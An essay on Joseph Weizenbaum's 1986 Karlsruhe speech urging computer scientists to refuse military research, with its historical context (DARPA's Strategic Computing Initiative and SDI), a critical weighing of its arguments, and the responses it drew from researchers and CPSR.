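# Weizenbaum's 1986 "Not Without Us" appeal against military computing research

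## What was the 1986 appeal, and what prompted it?

"Not Without Us" is the English title of a talk that Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor of computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave in Karlsruhe, West Germany, on 17 July 1986. Speaking in German to a conference of computing specialists, he said that the nuclear arms race could not go on without people like them and asked them to examine closely their own part in it.

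The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the German computing society, held the conference from 15 to 17 July on the theme of work and information technology. The professional meeting had no obvious connection to disarmament. The editors who first printed the speech listed speakers from Siemens, the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, universities and colleges, and institutes of employers' associations and trade unions. Partway through the speech, reprinted in German as *Ohne uns geht's nicht weiter* (Weizenbaum, 2021), Weizenbaum acknowledged that he was demanding the refusal of a whole profession. By the end, he said he had no right to demand anything of his listeners. He begged them to consider what their work brought about and what purposes it served, and then to ask themselves whether they wanted to serve those purposes with their own hands.

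### What Weizenbaum had already said

Weizenbaum came from a Jewish family that had fled Nazi Germany. In computing he was best known for ELIZA, a mid-1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions. He was disturbed that people took the imitation seriously. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that even when computers could do a task, the proper question was whether they should, and he ended the book by calling for the courage to say no. He had expressed some of these views at a RAND Corporation symposium in 1965, where he called computers potentially dangerous instruments and said that computer people would have to learn to refuse some work.

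By 1985 Weizenbaum was already making several of the points he would make in Karlsruhe. That April, ben-Aaron (1985) interviewed him for *The Tech*, MIT's student newspaper, in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*. Before coming to MIT in 1963, Weizenbaum had helped design a computerised banking system for the Bank of America, and ben-Aaron asked whether its social effects had worried him. "Not in the slightest," he answered, explaining that the technical problems were hard and he was enjoying himself too much. He said his attitude changed during his first ten years at MIT, the years of the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War, when he kept thinking of how German academics had behaved under Hitler.

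Weizenbaum told ben-Aaron that the first computers came out of military needs: artillery tables in the United States, codebreaking in England, and aircraft design in Germany. He said military money had paid for most computer research since, directly or indirectly. He disliked the word "defense", preferred "the military", and thought "killing people" better still. He dismissed two excuses, that someone else would do the work anyway and that a computer is a mere tool, and took up both again in the Karlsruhe speech. He thought most medical people would refuse to work on bacteriological warfare even if it promised useful antitoxins on the side, and that engineers might take the same position. He did not repeat this comparison in the speech. He admitted that he did not know whether MIT's younger computer scientists shared his concern, but he suspected they did not.

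He had discussed artificial intelligence (AI) in more detail in a Boston forum talk that was published in the spring of 1985. Early AI researchers, he said, wanted to build machines that solved problems the way people do, so they could learn about human thought. Now the military sponsored nearly all AI research and expected something usable in a weapons system within ten years, and the field had turned to building machines that performed well by whatever means. Until about four years earlier, he said, a researcher funded by the Pentagon could claim with some justification ("not much") to be doing pure science, but he thought that claim was becoming hard to maintain.

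Weizenbaum also worried that a student who wanted a topic with no military use might still find the money but would struggle to find a supervisor, because the big programmes had taken over the whole laboratory. He offered this as an insider's impression and gave no count of projects or students.

### Two Pentagon programmes

The programme he had in mind was the Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI). The Department of Defense announced it on 28 October 1983, and the department's research agency, DARPA, ran it as a ten-year effort involving industry, universities and government laboratories. DARPA was already the main sponsor of academic computer science. Over two decades it had spent some $500 million, much of it on general problems such as vision and the understanding of language. With SCI it wanted to turn that research into military systems, and it chose one demonstration project for each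 service:

- For the Army, an autonomous land vehicle that would drive itself across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, to a point about 50 kilometres away.
- For the Air Force, the pilot's associate, an AI system to assist a fighter pilot. It would take commands in spoken English, interpret intelligence data and ready the weapons, which would leave the pilot free for tactics.
- For the Navy, a battle management system that would interpret sensor data for the commander of an aircraft carrier group, simulate possible moves and recommend one.

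None of this was within reach in 1983. DARPA estimated that the land vehicle's vision system would need to execute 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when the most powerful supercomputers could execute 30 to 40 million. The naval system would need about 20,000 rules, but existing expert systems (programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules) rarely had more than 1,000. SCI therefore depended on advances in basic research, in fields where a doctoral student might be working without thinking about weapons. Weizenbaum had made the same point in Boston when he said that the three systems together could justify almost every branch of AI.

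He put the planned cost at $600 million over about five years. DARPA itself planned to spend roughly $1 billion by the end of the decade, which is broadly consistent with his figure given the longer period. Congress authorised $95 million for the 1985 fiscal year.

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed "Star Wars", was separate from DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI), despite their similar names and dates. President Reagan proposed SDI in March 1983 as a nationwide defence that would destroy nuclear missiles in flight, and a separate Pentagon body, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, managed it. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a collection of pieces from 1985 to 1987, treats the two as separate military projects and adds that nobody ever built the missile defence. DARPA's plan for SCI did, however, give missile defence as an extreme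 case in which commanders would have to rely almost completely on automated systems.

Weizenbaum knew both programmes and had brought them up with ben-Aaron, but in the printed speech he names only SCI. He does not mention SDI, under either of its names, in the German or the English text. This is a little surprising for July 1986, when many American scientists were boycotting SDI research money, and it means that the speech should not be read as a contribution to that boycott. One can only guess why he left SDI out, but SCI did suit his purpose better. He wanted to talk about researchers who did not think of themselves as weapons builders, and he allowed that his example, a doctoral student, might never have heard of SCI.

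### Pentagon money on campus

The two programmes were part of a wider return of the military to American universities. Robert Krinsky reported in *Science and the Military*, an early 1988 issue of the left-wing American magazine Science for the People, that the Department of Defense committed $1.1 billion to academic research and development in 1986, 126 percent more in real terms than in 1977. Part of that rise was a recovery, because funding had fallen after the campus protests against the Vietnam War and by 1975 was 48 percent below its 1969 level.

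According to Krinsky in Science for the People, SDI funding to universities rose sharply from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, before falling to $101.3 million in 1987, all in constant 1982 dollars. Even adjusted for inflation, the 1986 sum was well under a fifth of that year's Pentagon total. Most scientists working for the military had nothing to do with SDI, and a scientist who turned down SDI money could still be one of them.

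The military's share of funding also varied by field. In *Career Options*, the November/December 1986 issue of Science for the People, Seth Shulman estimated that the Pentagon supplied about a sixth of all federal money for universities, up from a tenth six years earlier. In electrical engineering, its share of federal funding was close to 60 percent. The Department of Defense paid for 16 percent of research at MIT in 1985. The magazine also printed a figure of 44 percent for MIT, but that figure includes all NASA and Department of Energy funding as military-related, which is a broad definition.

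Shulman also mentioned Weizenbaum, who had recently announced that he would not contribute in any way to military work in his field and had urged his colleagues to do the same. So Weizenbaum had already announced his own refusal when the English version of the speech came out.

### The West German setting

Weizenbaum began the speech by saying that whenever he came to Europe, and especially to West Germany, the normality of everyday life amazed him. He then listed what his hosts no longer noticed: the border with East Germany, soldiers of every kind, and how close every citizen was to a nuclear weapons depot. He also mentioned holes in the streets that he said the military would fill with nuclear landmines in an emergency to delay Soviet tanks. He thought Americans were hardly safer, since the Germans might die only ten minutes earlier in a war. But Americans worried less, he said, because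 they saw their missile silos only when someone chose to show them on television.

Later in the speech he said that every advance in computer vision would make Pershing and cruise missiles more accurate. His audience already knew about both missiles, because the United States had been deploying them in Europe since late 1983 despite protests from a large peace movement.

The other recent event was the explosion of the Chernobyl reactor on 26 April 1986, less than three months before the conference. West Germans had been living with the fallout and arguing about it. Weizenbaum borrowed a phrase in use that year, "Chernobyl is everywhere", to say that the threat of war was everywhere too. His larger goals included a world without nuclear weapons or nuclear power stations. This must have displeased some participants, since a nuclear research centre was among the institutions on the programme.

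### The printed versions

Weizenbaum revised the talk for the monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik*, which published it in September 1986 as "Ohne uns geht's nicht weiter" ("without us it can't go on"). No printed version is a transcript of the talk. The editors added the headings and the subtitle, on artificial intelligence and the responsibility of scientists. The 2021 reprint appeared in the journal of FIfF, the German association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility, of which Weizenbaum was a founding member.

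Weizenbaum made the English translation himself. It came out in the same issue as Shulman's article, and a note there gives the exact date of the talk. He sat on the magazine's editorial advisory board. He shortened the speech as he translated it, cutting what he had said about Chernobyl, a sarcastic aside thanking Ronald Reagan for the billions that had let the American military overpower Grenada, and a remark aimed at people who carry handsome placards at peace demonstrations while their daily work helps make the weapons possible.

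Other cuts matter more to the argument. In the German version he says outright that computer experts share the guilt for the dangerous state of the world, but in the English he says only that those who use their talents in the service of death have little right to curse politicians. He also left out a passage in which he placed the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that a technical development was safe from military use.

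The longest passage cut from the English version is an imagined conversation with a former colleague who is working on a computer suited to designing new hydrogen bombs. Weizenbaum asks him to picture himself in Hiroshima in 1945, watching people die without their skin, and to say whether he would do that again with his own hand. Weizenbaum says that if the colleague answers that only something so terrible can keep the peace, "then we can discuss it", but if he answers no, he has to stop the work. This is the only place in the speech where Weizenbaum allows for a listener who believes in nuclear deterrence.

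A few changes run the other way. For American readers, he added that the Draper Laboratory, a centre for missile guidance next door to his office, had once been part of MIT. He now wrote that the world should "perhaps" be rid of nuclear power stations. He also changed the ending. In the version that Science for the People printed, the question about one's own hands appears only in the middle, and the last sentence asks readers whether they are "in the service of life or of death". Weizenbaum had said almost the same thing a year earlier to a journalist writing about SCI.

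Neither *Blätter* in 1986 nor FIfF's journal in 2021 titled the German text "Nicht ohne uns", the literal equivalent of "Not Without Us", though people sometimes assume that was its title. The phrase appears near the end of the German text, where Weizenbaum says that it won't work without him, and then "Es geht auch nicht ohne uns" ("nor will it work without us"). He may have taken the English title from there.

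The speech was probably printed in English once more, in the March-April issue of Computers and People (1987), an American computing magazine. The issue lists an article by Weizenbaum called "Nuclear Weapons - And the Simplest Truths", which echoes a line about speaking the simplest truths that he attributes to George Orwell in the speech. The summary on the contents page also follows the speech closely, including the claim that over half the world's scientists and engineers work more or less for the military.

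## What does the speech argue, and do its arguments hold?

Weizenbaum claimed that the arms race couldn't go on without computer professionals. This applied especially to what he called the qualitative arms race, the competition to build better weapons. He said nobody could have developed the weapons that now threatened everyone on earth without the serious and even enthusiastic help of computer specialists. He concluded that they shared the blame for the state of the world, as specialists in other technical fields did, and that they had the power to change it.

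The premise is hard to dispute for the weapons of 1986, but Weizenbaum overreached when he added that without computer people, politicians could no longer threaten anyone. If every programmer in the world had stopped work, the existing warheads would still have been in their silos, and the stoppage could only have delayed the next generation of weapons.

"Not Without Us" also moves too quickly from saying that people are needed to saying that they are guilty. A weapons laboratory needs electricians and cooks as well. Blame depends on what people know and how closely their work is tied to the killing, and much of the rest of the speech is about these two conditions.

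Weizenbaum told his listeners that they were neither saints nor heroes, and that they would find courage once they understood that their present behaviour was more dangerous to them and their families than refusing would be. This doesn't quite work as an appeal to self-interest. The danger comes from what many people do together, so a programmer who resigns loses a job and is still about as likely to die in a nuclear war as before.

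### The kitten and the bear

Weizenbaum thought many of the people involved did not see what they were contributing to, and he used artificial intelligence as his example. Making a computer see or understand speech is a fascinating problem (he called such problems "sweet", borrowing Robert Oppenheimer's word), and in America the military usually paid for the work. A researcher could easily get lost in subproblems of subproblems, or hide in them, and end up telling fairy tales about the work.

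Weizenbaum had heard one of these from a doctoral student describing his planned dissertation. A child of six or seven sits in front of a colour screen showing a little bear and a kitten with a ball. The child tells the bear to say thank you whenever someone gives him something, and a pleasant synthetic voice replies that it has understood. Then the child tells the kitten to give her friend the ball. The kitten does, and the bear thanks her. The system would have to understand spoken instructions, translate them into changes to its own program and fit those changes in seamlessly. Weizenbaum called this far from trivial, and also touching.

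Weizenbaum then retold the story in a military setting. A fighter pilot's AI assistant reports an enemy tank column and asks for orders. The pilot tells it that when it sees something like that, it should destroy "the bastards" and record the action without bothering him. "Yes, sir!" it answers, and fires the rockets. In both scenes, someone speaks a standing instruction ("whenever this happens, do that"), and the machine later applies it by itself. The assistant was the pilot's associate, one of SCI's three planned applications.

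Weizenbaum used the example to attack the way computer scientists talk about their machines. He said he was not using it to condemn military systems, though he admitted in the German text that he would have enjoyed doing so. He argued that computer scientists numb their own ability to judge their work and recognise its end use by saying so readily that their machines see, understand and decide. In his example, the student thinks of toy animals, while some day a young man much like him, with parents and perhaps a girlfriend, burns to death. Weizenbaum called the psychological distance between the two astronomical.

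The example is very effective, but the evidence in it is thin. It involves one unnamed student, and there is no sign that anyone ever used his work in a weapon. In German, Weizenbaum treats the young man's death as a fact, but in the English version in Science for the People, he says only that the end use "will likely" cause it.

### With one's own hands

Weizenbaum proposed a test to close that distance. He recalled that during a hijacking in the Middle East, a well-known American journalist had suggested that Israel shoot ten of its prisoners every day until the hostages were free. Weizenbaum said nobody should propose such a thing unless he is prepared to go among the prisoners, look a man in the eyes, tell him he will die today, pull the trigger, and do it again the next day. He said computer professionals should think about their own work in the same way. In the English text, he explains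 that serving an end with one's own hands means doing it with the psychological distance to the final consequences "reduced to zero".

This is a good remedy for euphemism but a less reliable test of right and wrong, because people recoil from many things they approve of. For example, plenty of people who approve of surgery could not bring themselves to cut open a living patient.

Philosophers had already argued about how far to trust this kind of revulsion. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) discussed the charge that it is squeamish to refuse to do a terrible thing, even to prevent a worse one. He answered that the charge treats the feeling as merely an unpleasant experience, whereas the person who has it takes it as a sign that the act is wrong. Jonathan Glover replied to him in a 1975 paper on the excuse "it makes no difference whether or not I do it", later published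 in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). Glover pointed out that such feelings can mislead. An atheist brought up to go to church may feel guilty about lying in bed on a Sunday morning, and is right to ignore the feeling. The own-hands question is therefore a good way to begin thinking about one's work, but the answer still needs reasons.

MacIntosh (2022), in *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, defends the weapons industry partly because it leaves most people with "morally clean hands" when somebody has to do morally problematic things. Weizenbaum would surely have hated this argument, but his test does not refute it.

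The test is especially weak when applied to nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. If Weizenbaum's imagined colleague believes in deterrence, he can say that he would never repeat Hiroshima with his own hand and still go back to his hydrogen-bomb computer, because he thinks the bombs exist so that nobody will have to use them. The horror of the scene makes the threat effective. The step from "I could not do that" to "I must stop" therefore works only for someone who already rejects deterrence. In the German text, Weizenbaum offers to discuss deterrence with such a colleague but never does.

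Weizenbaum did have some material for a reply to the argument for deterrence. He mentioned that the technology itself might set off a war by accident, which no threat can prevent. He also said that weapons kill even when nobody fires them, because their cost condemns countless people, especially children, to hunger. (That assumes governments would otherwise spend the money on the hungry, which he does not show.) Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* adds another point by considering a designer whose country faces an imminent attack. She is fully justified in designing a weapon, but the design outlasts the emergency, and others can later use it for unjustifiable harms. Someone who accepts deterrence today therefore still has to think about who will have the bomb in fifty years.

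### Is a computer just a tool?

Weizenbaum often heard that a computer is only a tool, which people can use for good or evil. According to this argument, technicians cannot know how others will use their results, so nobody can hold them responsible. He met it at the neighbouring Draper Laboratory, which worked almost entirely on guiding missiles and submarines. Some people there told him that their systems had taken men to the Moon and back, just as they ensured that missiles aimed at Moscow would hit Moscow. They said they could not know in advance which goal they were serving.

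This was a feeble excuse from people at Draper, since they could see what the laboratory mainly did. The student with the kitten is a harder case, because he may have had no idea. Weizenbaum answers it with what he calls the core of the matter, that we now know for certain the military will take up every scientific and technical result if it possibly can. His examples are flight, nuclear fission, communications and above all the computer. In the German text, he therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies a military use. Technical people cannot escape the duty to ask how their work will ultimately be used, and once they know, they have to decide whether to serve that use themselves.

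This does answer "I could not have known", but as he words it, the claim covers nearly all of computing. If the military takes every usable result, neither turning down Pentagon money nor choosing a harmless topic achieves anything, and a better compiler is as suspect as a better guidance system. Hardly anyone could meet the burden of proof, because they would have to show that no army will ever find a use for their work. Weizenbaum cannot have wanted this conclusion, since he was asking his audience to examine their work, not to close their departments. To avoid it, he needed a way to compare cases by how likely military use is, how much the result adds to it, and what good the same result does elsewhere. He offers none, and he leaves the benefits of aircraft and telephones out of his examples.

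Shulman made a narrower argument a few pages earlier in Science for the People. He wrote that only about 2.5 percent of the military research and development budget went to basic science, less than half the share two decades earlier, and that the rest paid for applied work. He concluded that scientists who take this money have to acknowledge the direct connection between their research and the military effort. His argument applies to the people at Draper without condemning a student who has no military funding or purpose, though it would also excuse a student whose results end up in a cockpit.

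Weizenbaum had once tried to single out particular projects to reject, an approach that at least allowed other research. As Stephen Downes summarises it, he wanted scientists to reject research that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as coupling an animal's brain to a computer, and research with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, such as automatic speech recognition. Downes found the basis for these criteria weak. A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews lists some of Weizenbaum's reasons for opposing speech recognition: it might cost too much, the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and machines might monitor telephone calls. The student's talking bear depended on this technology.

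### A fire brigade and an "instant Auschwitz"

Weizenbaum was not a pacifist. He said that in the madhouse we now live in, a state needs its military just as a city needs its fire brigade, and that a technology is not evil merely because the military adopts it. But nobody, he added, wants a fire station on every corner, or a brigade that commits arson in the neighbouring villages as a sideline. In the English version, he called the arson "preventive". He thought the world was becoming more militarised every day, and that the superpowers were using small wars partly to test their high-tech weapons.

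The concession softens his claim about military uptake, because military use alone no longer condemns a piece of work. It also raises a question he leaves open. If a state needs a military, somebody has to build its radios and aircraft, yet Weizenbaum had publicly refused to contribute to military work in any way. His own example fits awkwardly with the concession. In West Germany in 1986, an enemy tank column would most likely have meant an invasion, and a pilot attacking it would have been acting as the fire brigade. The own-hands test cannot distinguish that pilot from an aggressor, because both would burn the man in the tank.

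The concession does not extend to nuclear weapons. Weizenbaum refused to call them weapons and said "mass murder machines" instead. He said a nuclear bomb is an "instant Auschwitz", without the railways, Eichmann or Mengele, but an Auschwitz just the same. He asked whether people who have understood this can work on systems that steer such bombs towards living cities.

Much of the speech's force comes from this comparison and from Weizenbaum's making it, as a Jewish refugee from Nazi Germany, in German to a German audience. The comparison explains why he can accept armies and still reject the bomb. It also connects to his point about distance, because the bomb does what the camp did without requiring anyone to face the victims.

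The comparison with the extermination camps is hard to dismiss as a description of what a nuclear attack does to the people of a city, but as an argument against deterrence it assumes what Weizenbaum needs to prove. The Nazis built the camps to kill the people they sent there, while governments with nuclear weapons said they kept the weapons to prevent a war. Someone can think deterrence is a reckless gamble and still see a difference. Weizenbaum also complained about language that stops people thinking, yet his own words make the deterrence question very hard to ask.

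### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Weizenbaum expected his listeners to say that refusing was useless. He called people's belief that they are powerless the most widespread mental illness of the time and a self-fulfilling delusion. Some would also object that if they refused, someone else would do the work. He replied that the same reasoning could justify any crime, such as stealing a sleeping drunk's money because the next man would take it anyway.

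That shows that the excuse is flawed, but not why. Glover begins with similar cases. He notes that somebody will always take the job of hired killer, or of overseer of a gas chamber at Bergen-Belsen, and that few of us would accept the excuse from them. Yet he thought the excuse very hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, since the drunk loses his money either way. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* describes how politicians have continued to use it to defend arms exports.

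The difficulty lies in the word "us", which can mean the whole group or each person in it. In an invented example, a weapons laboratory has ten posts and twelve equally qualified applicants. If one or two of them refuse on principle, the laboratory still fills every post. A third refusal leaves one post empty, and each further refusal empties one more. The laboratory therefore cannot go on without the twelve as a group, but it can go on without any particular one of them. Glover calls a sharp boundary like the one between the second and third refusals an absolute threshold.

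An applicant who does not know what the others will do has to think in probabilities. Her refusal leaves a post empty only if at least two of the other eleven refuse as well. If each of them has a 1 percent chance of refusing, independently of the rest, the chance that hers matters is about 0.5 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, it rises to about 30 percent. Refusal thus becomes much more effective as it becomes more common. (A real laboratory could of course raise salaries or train more people, which would push the threshold up.)

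Some contributions are too small to notice individually but do harm together. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits eat everyone's lunch, and Glover holds each of them responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a researcher's contribution to making missiles more accurate counts, however small, unless someone else would have made it anyway.

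Williams invented the best-known case of this kind. George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research more zealously. Williams thought a utilitarian would say that George should obviously take the job, and he doubted that this could be right. He argued that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do, and so cannot make sense of a person's integrity.

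George's case is harder than any Weizenbaum considers, because refusing makes things worse. The speech doesn't answer a listener who thinks he would do less harm in the laboratory than his replacement would. Glover discusses a scientist who takes the job and works as slowly as he can without getting fired, and warns that constant deceit is hard to confine to one part of a life.

Weizenbaum's second reply is that effectiveness is a matter of degree. He thought a strike by scientists would be effective, but he also had more modest aims. He hoped to rouse students and colleagues, to exchange encouragement with those who already agreed with him, and to get the subject onto the public agenda. "Courage, like fear, is catching!" he said. In the invented laboratory, this would mean raising the chance that the other eleven refuse.

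Glover himself answers the weapons scientist in much the same way, by looking for side effects that the excuse leaves out. Someone who refuses on principle may find more useful work, may make weapons research a little less respectable among colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Sometimes the effects reinforce themselves, as when a small party's votes persuade other people that it can win. Glover calls this a spiral. But nobody can say in advance how many refusals would start one, and Glover admits that for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, the side effects may not be enough to justify refusing.

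Williams likewise thought George was not a public enough figure to set a precedent. Weizenbaum was a famous professor announcing his refusal from a platform, so his reply applies better to him than to a junior programmer in the audience.

Programmers still face the question that ends the German text, whether to do the work with their own hands. A person can answer no without expecting to change anything. Glover discusses this attitude under the name of Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover objects that such people may keep their own hands clean while others suffer for it. This objection has force in George's case, but much less in the ordinary one. If an equally able and willing replacement really is waiting, refusing does not make the weapons any worse, and it mainly harms the person who refuses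 and their family.

### Making the impossible possible

Near the end of the speech, Weizenbaum described his larger goal of a world without nuclear weapons, in which no workers feed their families through work that leads to bloodshed and everyone has the material means to live in dignity. In the German text, he said that the technology to provide those means already existed and only the political will was missing.

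He knew that this sounded impossible, and quoted the writer and Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel as saying that we must believe the impossible is possible. He applied this to both atrocities and social change. If people had been able to believe that the land of poets and thinkers would build factories for killing human beings, he argued, they might not have had to experience Bergen-Belsen. He also said that 150 years earlier it had been "impossible" to abolish slavery in America, because the whole Southern economy depended on cotton and cotton depended on slaves. Slavery was abolished after a few dreamers in Massachusetts, and then a growing number of realists, decided that it had to be.

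The example of abolition is a fair reply to people who dismiss a goal as impossible. It also supports Weizenbaum's modest aims, since the early abolitionists put slavery on the agenda long before they could end it. It is a much weaker model for disarmament. American slavery ended through a civil war that the Union army won, not because the people who ran the plantations refused to go on. The United States could also abolish slavery without waiting for a rival to do the same.

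Nuclear disarmament differs in that respect. Glover remarks that a state which disarms alone under a balance of terror may be destroyed as a result. Weizenbaum says that fellow workers "in the wide world outside" share his listeners' power to stop the madness, but he does not explain how a programmer in a Soviet missile institute could have refused, or what would follow if only Western programmers refused.

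## How did computer scientists in North America and West Germany respond?

No account of how the Karlsruhe audience received the speech has come to light. In a note above Weizenbaum's text, the editors of *Blätter* thanked the head of the conference, Klaus Theo Schröder, for helping to arrange its publication, so he presumably thought the speech worth spreading.

No reply has been found from a researcher known to have had SCI or SDI funding. One may well exist, because the most likely sources still need a proper search: the CPSR Newsletter, the letters pages of Communications of the ACM (the monthly of the main American computing society), the GI's journal Informatik-Spektrum and FIfF's bulletin.

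Many computer scientists took public positions on military funding in the 1980s, but most did so before Weizenbaum's speech in July 1986. Those known to have responded to him did so a few months later, after he had made the same appeal in Canada.

### An audience that squirmed

In the autumn of 1986, Weizenbaum gave the Hagey Lectures, an annual series by distinguished researchers for the whole community at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. The first lecture was about the prospects for AI, and the second, "The Arms Race, Without Us", was about military research. Thompson (1986) reported in the student newspaper, in *Techno-savvy, education should be emphasized*, that Weizenbaum challenged everyone to ask whether their research really served a useful purpose.

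Dave Brewer, who heard the lectures, posted a summary on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that linked universities and companies. The summary shows that the second lecture followed the Karlsruhe speech closely, from the "mass murder machines" and the researchers' psychological distance to the claim that courage is infectious.

But at Waterloo he also went beyond the printed speech, in which he never mentions SDI, by saying flatly that it would not work. Thompson quotes him as saying that whenever he told people this, they answered that expert systems would take care of the problem. Brewer's summary includes a similar complaint, that part of the American military used AI to justify SDI because it could leave any difficult problem for AI to solve later.

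Brewer also reported that Weizenbaum wanted researchers to stop any work whose possible end use made them morally uncomfortable. Weizenbaum did not think this would end all research, but he would accept that result if it did. Nothing in the printed speech is as drastic. The report is weak evidence because it comes from a single listener, who warned that his summary might be inaccurate. If it is right, Weizenbaum had seen how much research his claim about military uptake might rule out.

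Brewer found Weizenbaum out of date on some technical matters and thought many of his solutions were too simple for a complicated world. But he agreed that researchers have to answer for their work, and that people often ignore this. "You have never seen an audience squirm" as this one did, he wrote. In his view, a once-leading researcher had told his contemporaries that they were morally bankrupt, and every one of them had a small, buried suspicion that he might be right.

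Brad Templeton, who ran a software company in Waterloo and had also been there, disagreed about the squirming. He said people squirmed because Weizenbaum told them only that they *might* be morally bankrupt. Weizenbaum kept insisting that his whole message was "examine the morality of what you are doing", which Templeton thought important but too little for an entire lecture. Listeners asked what sort of work people should abandon. According to Templeton, Weizenbaum answered with talk of grey areas and the need for miracles, and the only concrete things discussed were computer vision and natural-language interfaces that program themselves. (The second of these is a fair description of the student's kitten and bear.)

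Templeton's complaint seems justified. Weizenbaum didn't hand out a list because he wanted people to examine their own work. That may be enough for someone who has never questioned their work, but Templeton and the others who stood up at Waterloo had already done so and needed a way to tell one case from another.

Another contributor to the discussion, Bill Trost, disputed the one example that seemed clear, machine vision. He wrote that banning it would be like banning automatic transmissions because people can use them to make tanks. He argued that the danger lay in how machine vision was applied, unlike in genetic research, where the thing itself may be dangerous.

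This is the "just a tool" argument again, but it is better than the version Weizenbaum had heard at the Draper Laboratory because Trost does not pretend that nobody can foresee the use. The comparison is still too simple, because a tank can do without an automatic transmission, whereas SCI's land vehicle could not drive itself until somebody had solved the vision problem. How much research adds to a weapon surely matters, and by that measure Weizenbaum's choice of vision was reasonable.

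### Who is competent to judge?

The argument soon spread beyond Waterloo. Kenneth Laws, of the research institute SRI International, edited a digest of messages for people working in AI. *AIList Digest V4 #262* (Laws, 1986) and the issues that followed it carried mostly conference notices, seminar announcements and questions about software, but on 24 November Laws also included two messages under the heading of ethics.

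In the first, Tom Blenko replied to B. Lindsay Patten of Waterloo, who had defended Weizenbaum and took his real point to be that researchers should weigh the good and bad applications of their work. Blenko thought anyone who believed he could do that was "wildly mistaken". He doubted that technologists were competent to make such judgements. He complained that they kept telling him why SDI could not succeed, and that it had not occurred to them that its main consequences might be something other than a working defence. He dismissed the lecture as "amateur preaching" and asked why Weizenbaum didn't do some research and talk about that.

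Blenko's remark about SDI is shrewd. A missile shield that never worked might still change Soviet policy or support an industry, and a programmer has no special knowledge of either. But uncertainty about consequences does not justify continuing the work, because if nobody can judge the applications, neither can the people who order the research.

Will Clinger gave a different answer on Usenet, asking whether only professors of moral philosophy, theologians or politicians were to make moral judgements. He argued that citizens of a democracy have to judge the moral choices of the leaders they elect, and that anyone who can do that should be able to make their own. He praised Weizenbaum for reminding technical people that they, like everybody else, have to answer for the likely results of what they do. In the second message in the digest, Jess Anderson of Madison, Wisconsin, responded to Blenko's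 jibe about the audience by arguing that technical people who would sit and listen to intelligent opinions were better qualified to consider hard ethical questions than some supposed.

The most worried reply came from Eugene Miya of NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Re: AI and the Arms Race*, Miya (1986) dated the problem to 1939, when the physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner went to Einstein about nuclear energy and Einstein went to President Roosevelt. Miya thought Weizenbaum well placed to explain the technical side to those making the moral decisions, and accepted that Weizenbaum's values would colour the explanation. But he worried about restricting research. Brewer had asked whether it was time to halt or slow work such as machine vision, as biologists had once done with recombinant DNA. Miya recalled reading in the journal *Science* that many biologists now felt they had harmed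 their own interests, and he hoped AI researchers would not gag themselves.

None of these writers mentioned having a military grant or defended building weapons. They argued about whether engineers can foresee and judge the uses of their work, which was also Weizenbaum's subject. But about half an hour after the issue with Blenko's message, Laws sent out the programme of a conference on AI applications where two engineers from the company Magnavox were to speak on building military AI systems that the forces could field in the near term.

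### Would it work, or was it wrong?

CPSR was the American organisation closest to Weizenbaum's concerns, but it generally made a different argument. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace it to a mailing list about nuclear war that Severo Ornstein and others started in 1981 at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Fuchs-Kittowski (2023), in *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason*, remembers his friend Weizenbaum as a co-founder of CPSR with the AI researcher Terry Winograd, but this probably overstates Weizenbaum's part in a Californian group.

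CPSR members disagreed about whether to oppose military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Lucy Suchman often led these discussions. The first president, Brian Cantwell Smith, strongly favoured technical arguments, and CPSR mostly used those in public. In a newspaper advertisement, for example, it warned that computer failure or human error could set off a nuclear war.

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman applied the same reasoning to SCI in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1984. According to Finn and DuPont, the three argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations. They considered this a fundamental limit on reliability and opposed using such systems for decisions that might have devastating consequences.

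A supporter of nuclear deterrence could accept all of CPSR's technical objection, which made it useful in Washington. The objection also depended on the machines working badly. A pilot's associate that worked perfectly would remove much of it, but would have given Weizenbaum more reason to object, because it would help kill tank crews more reliably.

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, opposed SDI on technical grounds. He sat on a panel advising the project until 1985, when he resigned because, he wrote, its goals "cannot be attained". He did not share all of CPSR's objections to computing in nuclear weapons research, but CPSR circulated his reports and regarded him as an ally. In a passage of his resignation letter that Weizenbaum could have written, Parnas wrote that some of the first speakers could not hide their delight at the endless technical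 challenges that an unattainable goal offered them. But Parnas left one project because it could not succeed, while Weizenbaum asked whether people could serve the purpose of their work with their own hands, a question that applies even when the work succeeds.

Far more computer scientists supported SCI than SDI. Mark Stefik, an AI researcher at PARC, argued for it in 1985. According to Finn and DuPont, its supporters saw a chance to change computer science research for generations, which was exactly what CPSR feared. DARPA's managers had long experience of funding such research. Finn and DuPont write that the managers included the three military applications to satisfy the generals and to justify the programme to Congress.

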